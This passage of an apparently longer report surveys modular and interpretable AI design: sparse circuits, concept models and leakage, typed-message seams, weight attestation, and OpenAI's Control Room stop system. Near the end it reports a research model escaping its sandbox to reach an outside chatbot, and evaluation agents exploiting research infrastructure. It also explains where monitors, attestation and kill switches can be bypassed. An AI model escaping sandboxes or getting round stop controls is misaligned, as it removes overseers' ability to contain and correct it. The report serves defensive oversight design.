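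A test of removing experts from EMO could combine the controls from these studies. Researchers would remove the experts that virology text uses most, then measure the model's performance on virology, neighbouring biology and unrelated subjects. They would compare it with the same model with an equal number of randomly chosen experts removed, and with an EMO model trained without virology documents. They would then briefly retrain the edited model and the one trained without virology on the same passages, as Roland and colleagues did with GRAM.

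Removal would have worked if those two models performed alike on virology before and after retraining, and the edited model still performed as well on other subjects. The researchers would also have to vary the number of experts they removed, because the model might retain its virology abilities after losing 16 experts and lose them only along with much of the rest of biology. Another training run on a trillion tokens would be expensive, but Wang and colleagues have also trained a version of EMO on only 130 billion tokens, which would be enough for a first attempt.

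## Designing parts whose contents can be read

An operator can delete GRAM's virology module without being able to interpret the numbers in it. Researchers may know exactly what a neuron detects but be unable to delete it without damaging several other calculations that use it. Engram is only partly readable, because an operator can see how far its gate opens and edit its table but can't tell what a row means.

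Reading a model's internals matters more now because people can learn less from its written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs to know where a part begins and ends, and what the numbers or messages crossing its boundary mean. A value of 0.8 could be the probability that a road sign is round, or the strength of an unnamed mixture of shapes and colours. The inspector also needs evidence that the interpretation is faithful, meaning that the model uses the part as described.

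Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn faithfulness into something an inspector can test. The inspector first uses the reading to predict how an output score will change if someone alters the part, then alters the part and compares. The reading passes if

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the inspector will accept. Suppose that, according to a reading, a "chemistry" part adds 1.5 to the score of the word "acid". Switching the part off should then lower the score by 1.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, either the reading is wrong or other parts have compensated for the loss, and in both cases the inspector can't rely on it to predict what a change will do.

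The alteration also has to resemble something in the model's training. Otherwise the model's response may reflect only the disruption, as may have happened when DeepSeek's model ran without its Engram table. Finally, the part's name has to match what the part responds to. If the "chemistry" part also responds to hospitals, its label is misleading even if the prediction about "acid" is exactly right.

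Tools for reading finished models often don't meet this standard. A probe, for example, can show that a model's activations contain some information even if the model never uses it. Madsen and colleagues argue that developers should instead build readable parts into the model during training.

### Training with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary transformer each neuron connects to thousands of others, and superposition mixes several features in the same neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this mixing by removing most of the connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every update the training program kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a neuron had weights of 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.1 and the limit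 was two, only 0.9 and −1.1 would remain. The program gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

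One of these tasks is closing a quoted string in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

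This circuit can be read but not cleanly removed, because its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Deleting these four components would also disrupt whatever the other 32 edges do.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and understanding how it works lets people predict when the model will make a mistake. An attention head measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a later head compares the result with a threshold. If every opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, then after ten tokens a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the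 model should mistake it for a simple list.

Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, and that ordinary models of similar ability fail on them too. They also made the complete model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These two errors are strong tests of their reading of the circuit, because they derived the errors from the circuit and then observed them in the whole model.

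Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights makes a model of a given size easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they only partly explained the one that tracks a variable's type. OpenAI's summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

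So nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls having to train special models a downside, which they accept because the training makes the circuits so clean. They would rather use sparse models to study ordinary ones.

In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

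### Checking that a circuit is the model's own

A small circuit that performs a task may not be what the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does an absurd task, continuing prompts like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time, although a model trained on ordinary stories has no reason to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

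Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every example in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and it often found circuits that used only the second rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The complete model handled 81% of those same-gender sentences correctly, so it must have been doing something else. Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed.

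Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. By choosing which parts to delete, the search can assemble a circuit that the intact model never used. Drori's version may have been especially prone to this because it set deleted parts to zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits but, as Drori concedes, perhaps less faithful ones. A reply to the post suggests letting an adversary choose which unused parts to switch back on, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary picks.

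Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their own circuits. In addition to the predicted bracket errors, they found that performance on the tasks collapsed when they deleted the circuits from otherwise intact models. They agree, however, that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

Interpreting individual weights avoids the need to search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Deleting one weight, for example, changed predictions most at the words "import" and "from".

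To check a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance this way, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and work reliably on new text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, and 9.6% in Drori's. In two ordinary models, 1.5% and 0.4% were.

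Sparse training evidently makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the working weights still had no description that passed. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules, which covered only nearby words, could not express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so an inspector would need further evidence of what it does to follow a decision from start to finish.

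### Reading a traffic sign through named concepts

Concept-based models reverse the order of work. Developers choose the names first and then train the model to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part converts the input into values for named concepts, and a second part makes the decision from those values alone:

input → concepts → decision

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues built a version of this for German traffic signs. A separate image network detects each concept, such as "round", "red border", "number 5" or "bicycle". The simplest way to combine the results is to compare them with a table of the concepts each type of sign should have and choose the closest match.

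The researchers could see a danger in this table before they had trained anything. The Yield sign and the Bicycles Crossing sign are both white triangles with a red border, and in the original list of 43 concepts they differed only in the bicycle. If the bicycle detector missed the bicycle, the remaining concepts would match Yield exactly. Most other triangular warning signs had the same problem, and a self-driving car that confuses them with Yield could cause an accident.

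The researchers fixed this by splitting "triangle" into two concepts, since the Yield triangle points down and the others point up. The relevant part of the table now looks like this:

| | Points up | Points down | White | Red border | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles Crossing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yield | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph with the bicycle missed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

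The photograph differs from Bicycles Crossing in one column and from Yield in two, so the model still classifies it correctly. In tests with simulated detector errors, the model recognized Yield signs considerably more robustly after the change.

Separate detectors are also easy to repair. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak ones with extra photographs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections and left the other 40 unchanged. For each of the four, they used only the collections that showed its concept. An ordinary classifier would have needed all the collections to share the same types of sign. Overall accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, or about one more sign classified correctly in every 600.

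An inspector can read each detector's output but not how the detector produced it, because the detector is an ordinary image network. If the output "red border" is wrong, the inspector can see the error and replace the detector, but would still need other methods to find the cause.

### Named concepts in a language model

People designed traffic signs to differ in a few visible features, but most text has no short list of features that distinguish it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy because it discards whatever the chosen concepts don't cover. Recent designs therefore add a second path to carry that information.

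The largest example is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. To get a list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues had software tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label short passages of the training text with them. Between Steerling's transformer layers and its final output, they inserted a concept layer that splits the activations into a sum:

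h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns in training, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible next word also splits exactly into these three contributions.

Suppose that for the word "acid" the named concepts contribute 3, the unnamed ones 4 and the remainder 1, for a score of 8. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction goes through concepts by dividing the first two amounts by the total, ignoring signs:

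(3 + 4) ÷ (3 + 4 + 1) = 0.875

Steerling's average of 0.876 is less impressive than it sounds because the measure includes unnamed concepts. In the example, only 3 of the 8 points come from concepts an inspector can name.

The names seem reasonable. People rated how well names fitted lists of characteristic words, giving automatically generated names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people an average of 3.50. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept makes Steerling more likely to write, and its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

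Steerling's average score on standard tests is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues tested the layer more directly by training smaller models with and without it. They found a small penalty that did not grow with scale, though some of their estimates were very uncertain. The concept measures also improved in larger models. The penalty is far smaller than that of sparse weights, but the concept layer makes only the last step readable. The transformer layers underneath remain as hard to read as any others, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

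An operator can also reduce the effect of a named concept. Simply subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been suppressing them. Steerling therefore subtracts a concept's effect only from the words it promotes. It also pushes the activations in later layers away from the concept. Neither step deletes anything from the weights, so the model still contains its information about publishing.

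### How labels become false

The main objection to all these designs is that parts trained together can learn to pass information that the agreed labels don't describe, even though the boundaries between the parts stay in place. Researchers who work on concept models call this leakage.

Suppose developers trained the traffic-sign detectors and the final classifier together, rewarding them mainly for naming the right sign. The "red border" detector might learn to output 0.91 for a speed limit of 30 and 0.99 for a speed limit of 50. Both signs have red borders, so both values are correct when rounded to "yes". But the classifier can learn to read the speed limit from the second decimal place. An inspector would see "red border: yes" and not know that the classifier had used this value to choose the speed limit. If the inspector corrected 0.91 to 1, the model might change its answer from 30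 to 50.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trace much of the problem to this kind of joint training, which makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ · L_concepts + L_decision

L_concepts is the error on the concepts, L_decision is the error on the final answer, and λ sets how much the concepts count. In one experiment, a model had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and then answer yes if either was true. With λ at 0.01, the model's value for the first concept also revealed the second concept and the final answer. Its values were distributed more like those of the final answer than those of the first concept.

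An incomplete list of concepts makes this worse. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the image contains any hint of this, the model can improve its recommendations by encoding the hint in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

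Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It can even raise accuracy, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses to measure leakage. If perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow at most 90% accuracy, and a model that supposedly uses only those concepts reaches 94%, the extra 4 points must come from other information. The same paper warns that human corrections can make such a model less accurate, because they overwrite the hidden information with the concept's true value.

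Other measures look at each concept separately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the decision as

I(ĉ; Y) > I(c; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Y is the right decision, c is the concept's true value and ĉ is the value the model computes. Whether a sign has a red border reveals nothing about whether its speed limit is 30 or 50. If a new classifier can tell the two apart from the "red border" value alone, that value is leaking. This needs examples with correct concept labels, and it can only reveal leakage about decisions that someone thought to test.

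Parisini and colleagues found that their own leakage scores were good predictors of how models respond to human corrections. They also cite evidence that leakage can make it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's decisions.

Steerling's exact arithmetic does not prevent a concept from carrying information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution to a word's score would still be correct, and turning the concept down would have exactly the predicted effect, but an inspector would think that gender had played no part.

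### Ways to prevent leakage

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the parts separately and have the detector pass on only a yes or no. Training then gives the detector no information about which decision its output will support, and a yes or no can't carry the extra information that a decimal score could. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition.

Heidemann and colleagues' results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost when detector outputs are rounded to yes or no. Their detectors trained separately, and the best result, 97.66%, used outputs between 0 and 1. With rounded outputs, the same method scored 96.01%. A detector's uncertainty is useful and legitimate information, so the extra accuracy didn't necessarily come from leakage. But a developer who wants the strict guarantee has to give up that information.

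Several other remedies try to keep more of the accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses the information bottleneck, a training method that penalises a representation for holding more information than it needs. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary language. An existing model describes the image in several captions, and a separate text classifier classifies the image from the captions alone. The captioning model stays fixed, so it can't learn to hide signals for the classifier. Captions can include details that nobody thought to list, but also details that an inspector would prefer the classifier not to use.

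Developers can also give the extra information its own path. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), information that bypasses the concepts can be useful when the list is incomplete and developers control it well, but information about one concept hidden in another is always undesirable. Steerling's unnamed concepts provide such a path. While training Steerling, Madsen and colleagues also replaced the model's values for the named concepts with the correct labels, at every training step at first and less often later. This kept the model's later computations from depending entirely on anything hidden in those values.

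A further penalty discourages overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, but it detects only linear relationships and adjusts only the unnamed concepts. The rest of the time, the named values are still decimals trained together with the final output. These measures should reduce leakage in Steerling, but they can't rule it out.

### Components that exchange typed messages

A system can also consist of separate programs and models that communicate only through messages people can read. Many AI assistants already work roughly like this, with one step interpreting a request, another looking up documents and a third taking an action. The rules for these exchanges are often scattered across each model's instructions, so it is hard to tell which parts need retesting after a rule changes.

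Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose putting a checkpoint, which they call a symbolic seam, at each connection. The messages are typed, meaning that every field has a declared kind of value, such as a date or an amount of money. In simplified form, a seam does the following:

(incoming message, rules version v) → (outgoing message, status, trace)

The status records whether the message passed, and the trace records which version of the rules applied and what evidence the check used.

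Suppose an office assistant receives a request for a laptop. One model turns it into a message with the fields "action: buy", "cost: 1,800" and "approved by: nobody". Version 7 of the rules requires a manager's approval for purchases above 1,500, so the seam blocks the message and logs the reason. If the company later raises the limit to 2,000, it publishes version 8 without retraining any model. It can also run last month's messages through the new rules to see which decisions would change, and return to version 7 if version 8 causes problems.

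The seams should also make components easier to replace. As in Parnas's information hiding, the other components depend only on the agreed messages. If those messages stay the same, the operator needs to retest only the new component and the seams next to it. Learned components complicate this because they make mistakes at varying rates, so Schuler and colleagues would let the agreement include statistical promises. For example, when a component reports 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time. Checking this at a seam would require records of many messages.

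Schuler and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment, and they list open problems such as how to keep the traces faithful to what the system did. A trace can show that the system followed its rules, but not why the first model inferred that the employee wanted a laptop. Schuler and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because an engineer can verify compliance with a stated rule.

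Leakage could affect these systems too. If the model that writes purchase requests trains together with the model that carries them out, the first might learn to write 1,799 instead of 1,800 when an order is urgent, and the second might learn to process such orders first. Both messages are valid, so someone reading the log would see nothing unusual. Narrow types leave less room for hidden signals. Ten yes-or-no fields allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages, while a single free-text field allows vastly more.

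An operator could look for such signals by changing messages in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rounding the costs or rewording the text, and checking whether the system performs worse. A stricter test would replace one component with one trained separately to follow only the written specification. If the system then did much worse, even though the new component was just as good on its own, the original components had probably been relying on something not in the specification.

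Schuler and colleagues accept that components trained together may perform better because they can use hidden connections. Developers therefore have to decide where a readable boundary is worth the possible loss in performance. For example, a readable boundary just before a payment lets an operator see and block the payment even if none of the earlier models can be read.

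## Hardware that stores, guards and stops the parts

A module is also a set of numbers in particular pieces of hardware, and an operator who wants to remove it has to know which pieces. The virology module in the 800-million-weight GRAM model shows how small such a set can be. Roland and colleagues gave it 49.2 million weights, so at two bytes per weight it takes up

49.2 million × 2 bytes = 98.4 million bytes, or about 98 megabytes

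A minute of high-definition video from a phone is about the same size.

### From the disk to the chip and back

When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. A weight file usually begins with an index that gives the name, dimensions and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers in the matrices. GRAM puts a piece of the virology module in every MLP block, so these pieces may be scattered through the file unless the developer saves them separately. A separate file is easier to manage because ordinary storage software can control and record who reads it.

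When the server starts, the weights pass through its ordinary memory on the way to the AI chip. Ma and colleagues give a speed of 64 gigabytes per second for a current link between a server and its chips. At that speed, the virology module would cross in about 1.5 milliseconds. Reading it from disk takes longer, but still a fraction of a second.

The operator can take the module out of use in several ways:

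| | Where the weights remain | What brings the module back |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply its output by zero | Chip memory, disk and backups | Changing one setting |
| Overwrite its weights in chip memory with zeros | Disk and backups | Reloading the file, perhaps automatically after a restart |
| Never load it | Disk and backups | Loading the file |
| Delete every copy | Nowhere, if the operator found them all | Training the module again |

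Multiplying a module's output by zero is the most convenient way to turn it off, because one server can hold all four modules (394 megabytes in total) and switch on different ones for different users. But a bug or an intruder could then give the wrong person access to the virology module by changing only one setting. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which people and programs get only the permissions their task requires. Applied strictly, this principle would keep the virology file off every server that serves the general public. The vaccine laboratories would then need their own servers, which GRAM is meant to make unnecessary.

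Overwriting a module's weights with zeros protects against a wrong setting only until the server restarts, so the operator also has to remove the module from the list of files the server loads.

Deleting every copy is hard. An ordinary delete command often removes only the disk's record of where the file was, and the data stays there until something overwrites it. Copies may also exist in backups and on other servers. Developers also save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a failure. Roland and colleagues trained each module with its own AdamW optimizer, a common update method that keeps two running averages for every weight. If a checkpoint stores each weight and its two averages at four bytes apiece, it holds another 590 megabytes for this module.

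Encryption makes it easier to disable every copy of a module. The operator stores the module only in encrypted form, keeps the key in a single secure device and destroys the key when nobody should use the module any more. The key may be only 32 bytes long, and without it all the encrypted backups are useless. However, the chip needs the decrypted weights to run the module, and anyone who copied them from memory can still use them after the key is destroyed.

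A file this small is as easy to copy as to delete. Copying it takes about 8 thousandths of a second over a network that carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, another speed that Ma and colleagues consider. An operator who searches every machine the company owns may still not know whether someone else has the module. A developer who keeps the 40 million tokens of virology text could also train a new module.

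### Checking which parts are running

An operator who has removed the virology module from a server will want evidence that it is gone and that nothing else has changed. The simplest check is a checksum. If a file contains the weights 3, 8 and 5, the operator can record their sum, 16. An accident that turns the 8 into a 9 changes the sum to 17. But an intruder could change the weights to 4, 7 and 5, which also add up to 16.

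A cryptographic hash prevents this kind of forgery. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of 256 bits (ones and zeros). Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated number, and no one knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. Engram's lookup uses a much simpler hash, which often sends different phrases to the same row.

If the hash of the virology file matches the recorded one, the file is bit-for-bit identical to the one the operator hashed. The match is no evidence that the original file was safe, and it is unreliable if an intruder could also have replaced the recorded hash. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because a tiny adjustment to one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as swapping in a different model. Hashing each module separately does show which one has changed.

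A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person may have stolen the key, or may be a developer who didn't know the model contained a backdoor.

Signatures also stay valid after the developer's plans change. If last month's release included a virology module and this month's does not, an intruder could reinstall last month's files and every signature would pass. To prevent this, the developer can sign a list containing a version number, the hash of each permitted module and the permitted settings, and program the servers to reject any list older than the latest one.

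Hashes and signatures describe files, but the operator needs to know what a distant server has loaded. In attestation, a chip reports this with a private key that the manufacturer built into it. As the server starts, each program hashes the next program or file before using it. The chip adds each new hash h to a running record r:

r_new = H(r_old, h)

H is a cryptographic hash function. Software can add to r but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on all the items the server recorded and their order. A server that loads its startup code, the model software, the core weights and the virology module ends up with a different r from one that stops after the core weights.

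To check a server, the operator sends it a new random number. The chip signs this number together with r and returns both. Without the random number, an intruder could record a reply from before the virology module was loaded and resend it later.

A correct reply proves that a chip with a genuine key recorded those hashes. It covers the model's weights only if the loading program hashed them, and many systems record only the programs that run at startup. The reply also describes the weights as they were loaded, so an intruder who later finds a flaw in the software might change them in memory without changing r. If the server holds several modules and switches between them, r shows that the virology module was available but not whether it contributed to a particular answer, so the operator also needs a log of the module settings.

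The operator has to trust that the manufacturer made the chip properly and that nobody has extracted its key. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so it can provide good evidence that virology is missing from one server, but not from every server in the world.

### Error-correcting memory

Weights can also change by accident after loading. Radiation, heat or a worn memory cell can turn a one into a zero, and such faults can ruin a model's accuracy. Servers and AI chips therefore often use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that can show where an error is.

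A small version protects four bits with three check bits. Check A covers bits 1, 2 and 4, check B covers bits 1, 3 and 4, and check C covers bits 2, 3 and 4. Each check bit is 0 if the bits it covers contain an even number of ones, and 1 otherwise. For the data 1011, the check bits are A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0.

Suppose a fault turns bit 3 into a zero, so the memory holds 1001. The memory controller recalculates the check bits and gets A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. A matches its stored value, but B and C do not. Bit 3 is the only bit covered by both B and C but not by A, so the controller can turn it back into a one. If only one check had failed, the error would have been in that check bit.

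A common design for servers adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which would add about 12 megabytes for the virology module. It corrects any single wrong bit in each 72-bit group and detects any two, but larger errors can go undetected or cause the controller to change a bit that was correct.

Error-correcting memory does not protect weights from an intruder or a careless engineer, because the controller calculates matching check bits for any new weight that software writes. To find such changes, an operator has to rehash the weights in memory while the model is running and compare the result with the signed list.

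### Weights fixed in the silicon

An operator could avoid many of these problems if nobody could rewrite the weights. In February 2026 Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip with the weights of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B fixed in read-only memory during manufacture. According to *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's chief executive, Bajic, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best. Willison (2026) found the demonstration so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot.

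Taalas built the chip for speed and low cost, because an ordinary chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from separate memory. As a by-product, neither an intruder who takes over the server nor a faulty update can alter the 8 billion weights. The chip can't run any other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

The remaining rewritable memory holds any LoRA adapters and the stored attention results for the current text. The operator can also change how much text the model takes into account. An adapter can change the model's behaviour considerably, so the operator still has to hash and sign adapters and restrict who may load them.

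Correcting a wired model is much harder. Suppose a future chip had GRAM's core and virology module built in, with no switch between them. The module adds 640 neurons to every MLP block. An adapter would generally need an inner dimension of 640 to cancel the module exactly, because it would have to offset the output weights of all 640 neurons. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 could offset only part of those weights. Developers could instead train the adapter to make the model avoid virology, but the knowledge would remain in the chip, and removing the adapter would make it accessible again. The correction would also sit in the only part of the model that an intruder could change.

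A designer could build in a switch for each module. The operator could then turn off the virology module, but couldn't repair an error in the core without a new chip. Bajic says it takes two months to go from receiving a new model to having it in hardware. Until the new chip arrives, the operator has to accept the flaw, work around it with an adapter or stop using the chips.

The wired model also differs slightly from the one Meta released. Taalas stores the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits instead of the usual 16, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality. Tests of the original model therefore can't replace tests of the chip. A mistake in converting the weights would be permanent, because they are wired into the chip.

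### Partitions in aircraft computers

Aircraft engineers have an established way to contain one part's failure without making everything permanent. Older aircraft had a separate computer for most functions. Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on a shared computer, which saves weight and wiring but could let a fault in a minor function disturb a vital one. ARINC 653, a standard for these computers' operating systems, prevents this by giving each function its own partition.

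Each partition has its own area of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each also has fixed time slots on the processor. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, for example, the flight displays might get 50, fuel management 30 and the maintenance log 20. If the maintenance log gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds, and the displays still get their 50. Partitions exchange data only through channels the engineers declared in advance. The operating system can restart one partition while the others continue.

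This also makes approval easier. The maintenance program doesn't have to meet the strict standards for the flight displays, because the engineers can show that it won't take memory or processor time from the displays if it fails. When the engineers change the program, they can limit most of the new testing to it and its channels.

An operator could put GRAM's virology module in its own protected area of memory, but this would help much less. Suppose the module normally adds 2 to a number the next layer receives, and a fault makes it add 2,000. The fault would spread through the output the module is supposed to pass on. No partition rule would stop it, because the module would have written nothing outside its own memory and finished on time.

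Bad data can also travel between aircraft partitions, such as when a fuel program sends a wrong reading through a permitted channel. But engineers know what the reading means, so the receiving program can be written to reject a negative amount of fuel or compare the reading with a second sensor. Most numbers inside a neural network have no specification to check them against. A limit on size would catch the 2,000 but not a 3 that should have been a 2, and many such small errors could change an answer.

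Engineers also design the displays to work without the maintenance log. If a network's core learns to rely on a module during training, even a perfect partition can't remove that dependence.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in safety arguments in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It treats structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal, but expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

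Hardware partitions are more useful for separating the model from its safeguards than for dividing the model itself. The model, the program that monitors it, the logs and the stop control can each have their own processor and memory. If the model's server is overloaded or an intruder takes it over, the others can keep working.

### Stopping the system from outside

This separation matters most for the stop control. If the program that runs a model also handles the command to stop it, the command works only while that program works. A model with access to its own software might have changed the program, or the program might have crashed or contain a bug. HAL 9000's design had the same flaw, because HAL controlled the doors between Bowman and its modules.

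In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a gap in its sandbox, the restricted environment for training, to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV does not report that the model interfered with the stop.

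In November OpenAI announced a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (*Control Room*). OpenAI treats the system as one of several layers of protection, which also include sandboxes, alignment and monitoring (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how the system stops a researcher's job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. When the job starts, Control Room gives its program an identification number, which the program must send with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, receives each request and checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated, and the engine then refuses the job's requests.

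Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own program carrying out a stop command. OpenAI chose the inference engine for the safeguard because researchers constantly write and change their own job programs, where it could easily go missing. The inference software has fewer and more uniform routes to the model, so it's easier to put a check on each one.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each request with Control Room. A job can therefore continue briefly after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Faster hardware would make this more urgent, since a model that writes 17,000 tokens per second could produce 595,000 in 35 seconds.

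A stop control also needs a rule for its own failure. OpenAI's system is designed to fail closed, so if Control Room is unavailable, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that this rule applied first to research on the most advanced models, with the rest due to follow within days. Failing open would let work continue during a fault, but anyone who could crash Control Room could then disable the stop. Failing closed is safer, though the same attack would halt the research.

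The 35-second limit starts only when Control Room receives the instruction. In September the monitor raised the alarm, and much of the delay came from a failed automatic stop and uncertainty about what to do. Control Room addresses part of this by letting a monitor order a stop itself. But the job still continues if the monitor fails to detect the problem or a reviewer hesitates.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's program can keep running after a stop cuts off its access to the model. If the program had already started a script that the model wrote to copy files, the script might finish. A copy of the model running outside the controlled engines wouldn't need permission, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for such copies. CIOL also points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many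 stops were false alarms.

Control Room ends a whole job, but an operator could use the same kind of check for individual modules. The engine would check whether a job may use the virology module as well as whether it may run, and would leave the module out if the job wasn't approved to use it. The operator could then withdraw the module from every unapproved job with one central change instead of a change on each server.

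All of this depends on the inference engine's software. An intruder or a model that took control of the engine could skip the check, and CIOL reports that agents in OpenAI's evaluations exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure in July. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, warns that current safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that someone can shut the system down. He wants real-time kill switches built into the hardware of AI clusters, along with sensors that detect abnormal behaviour.

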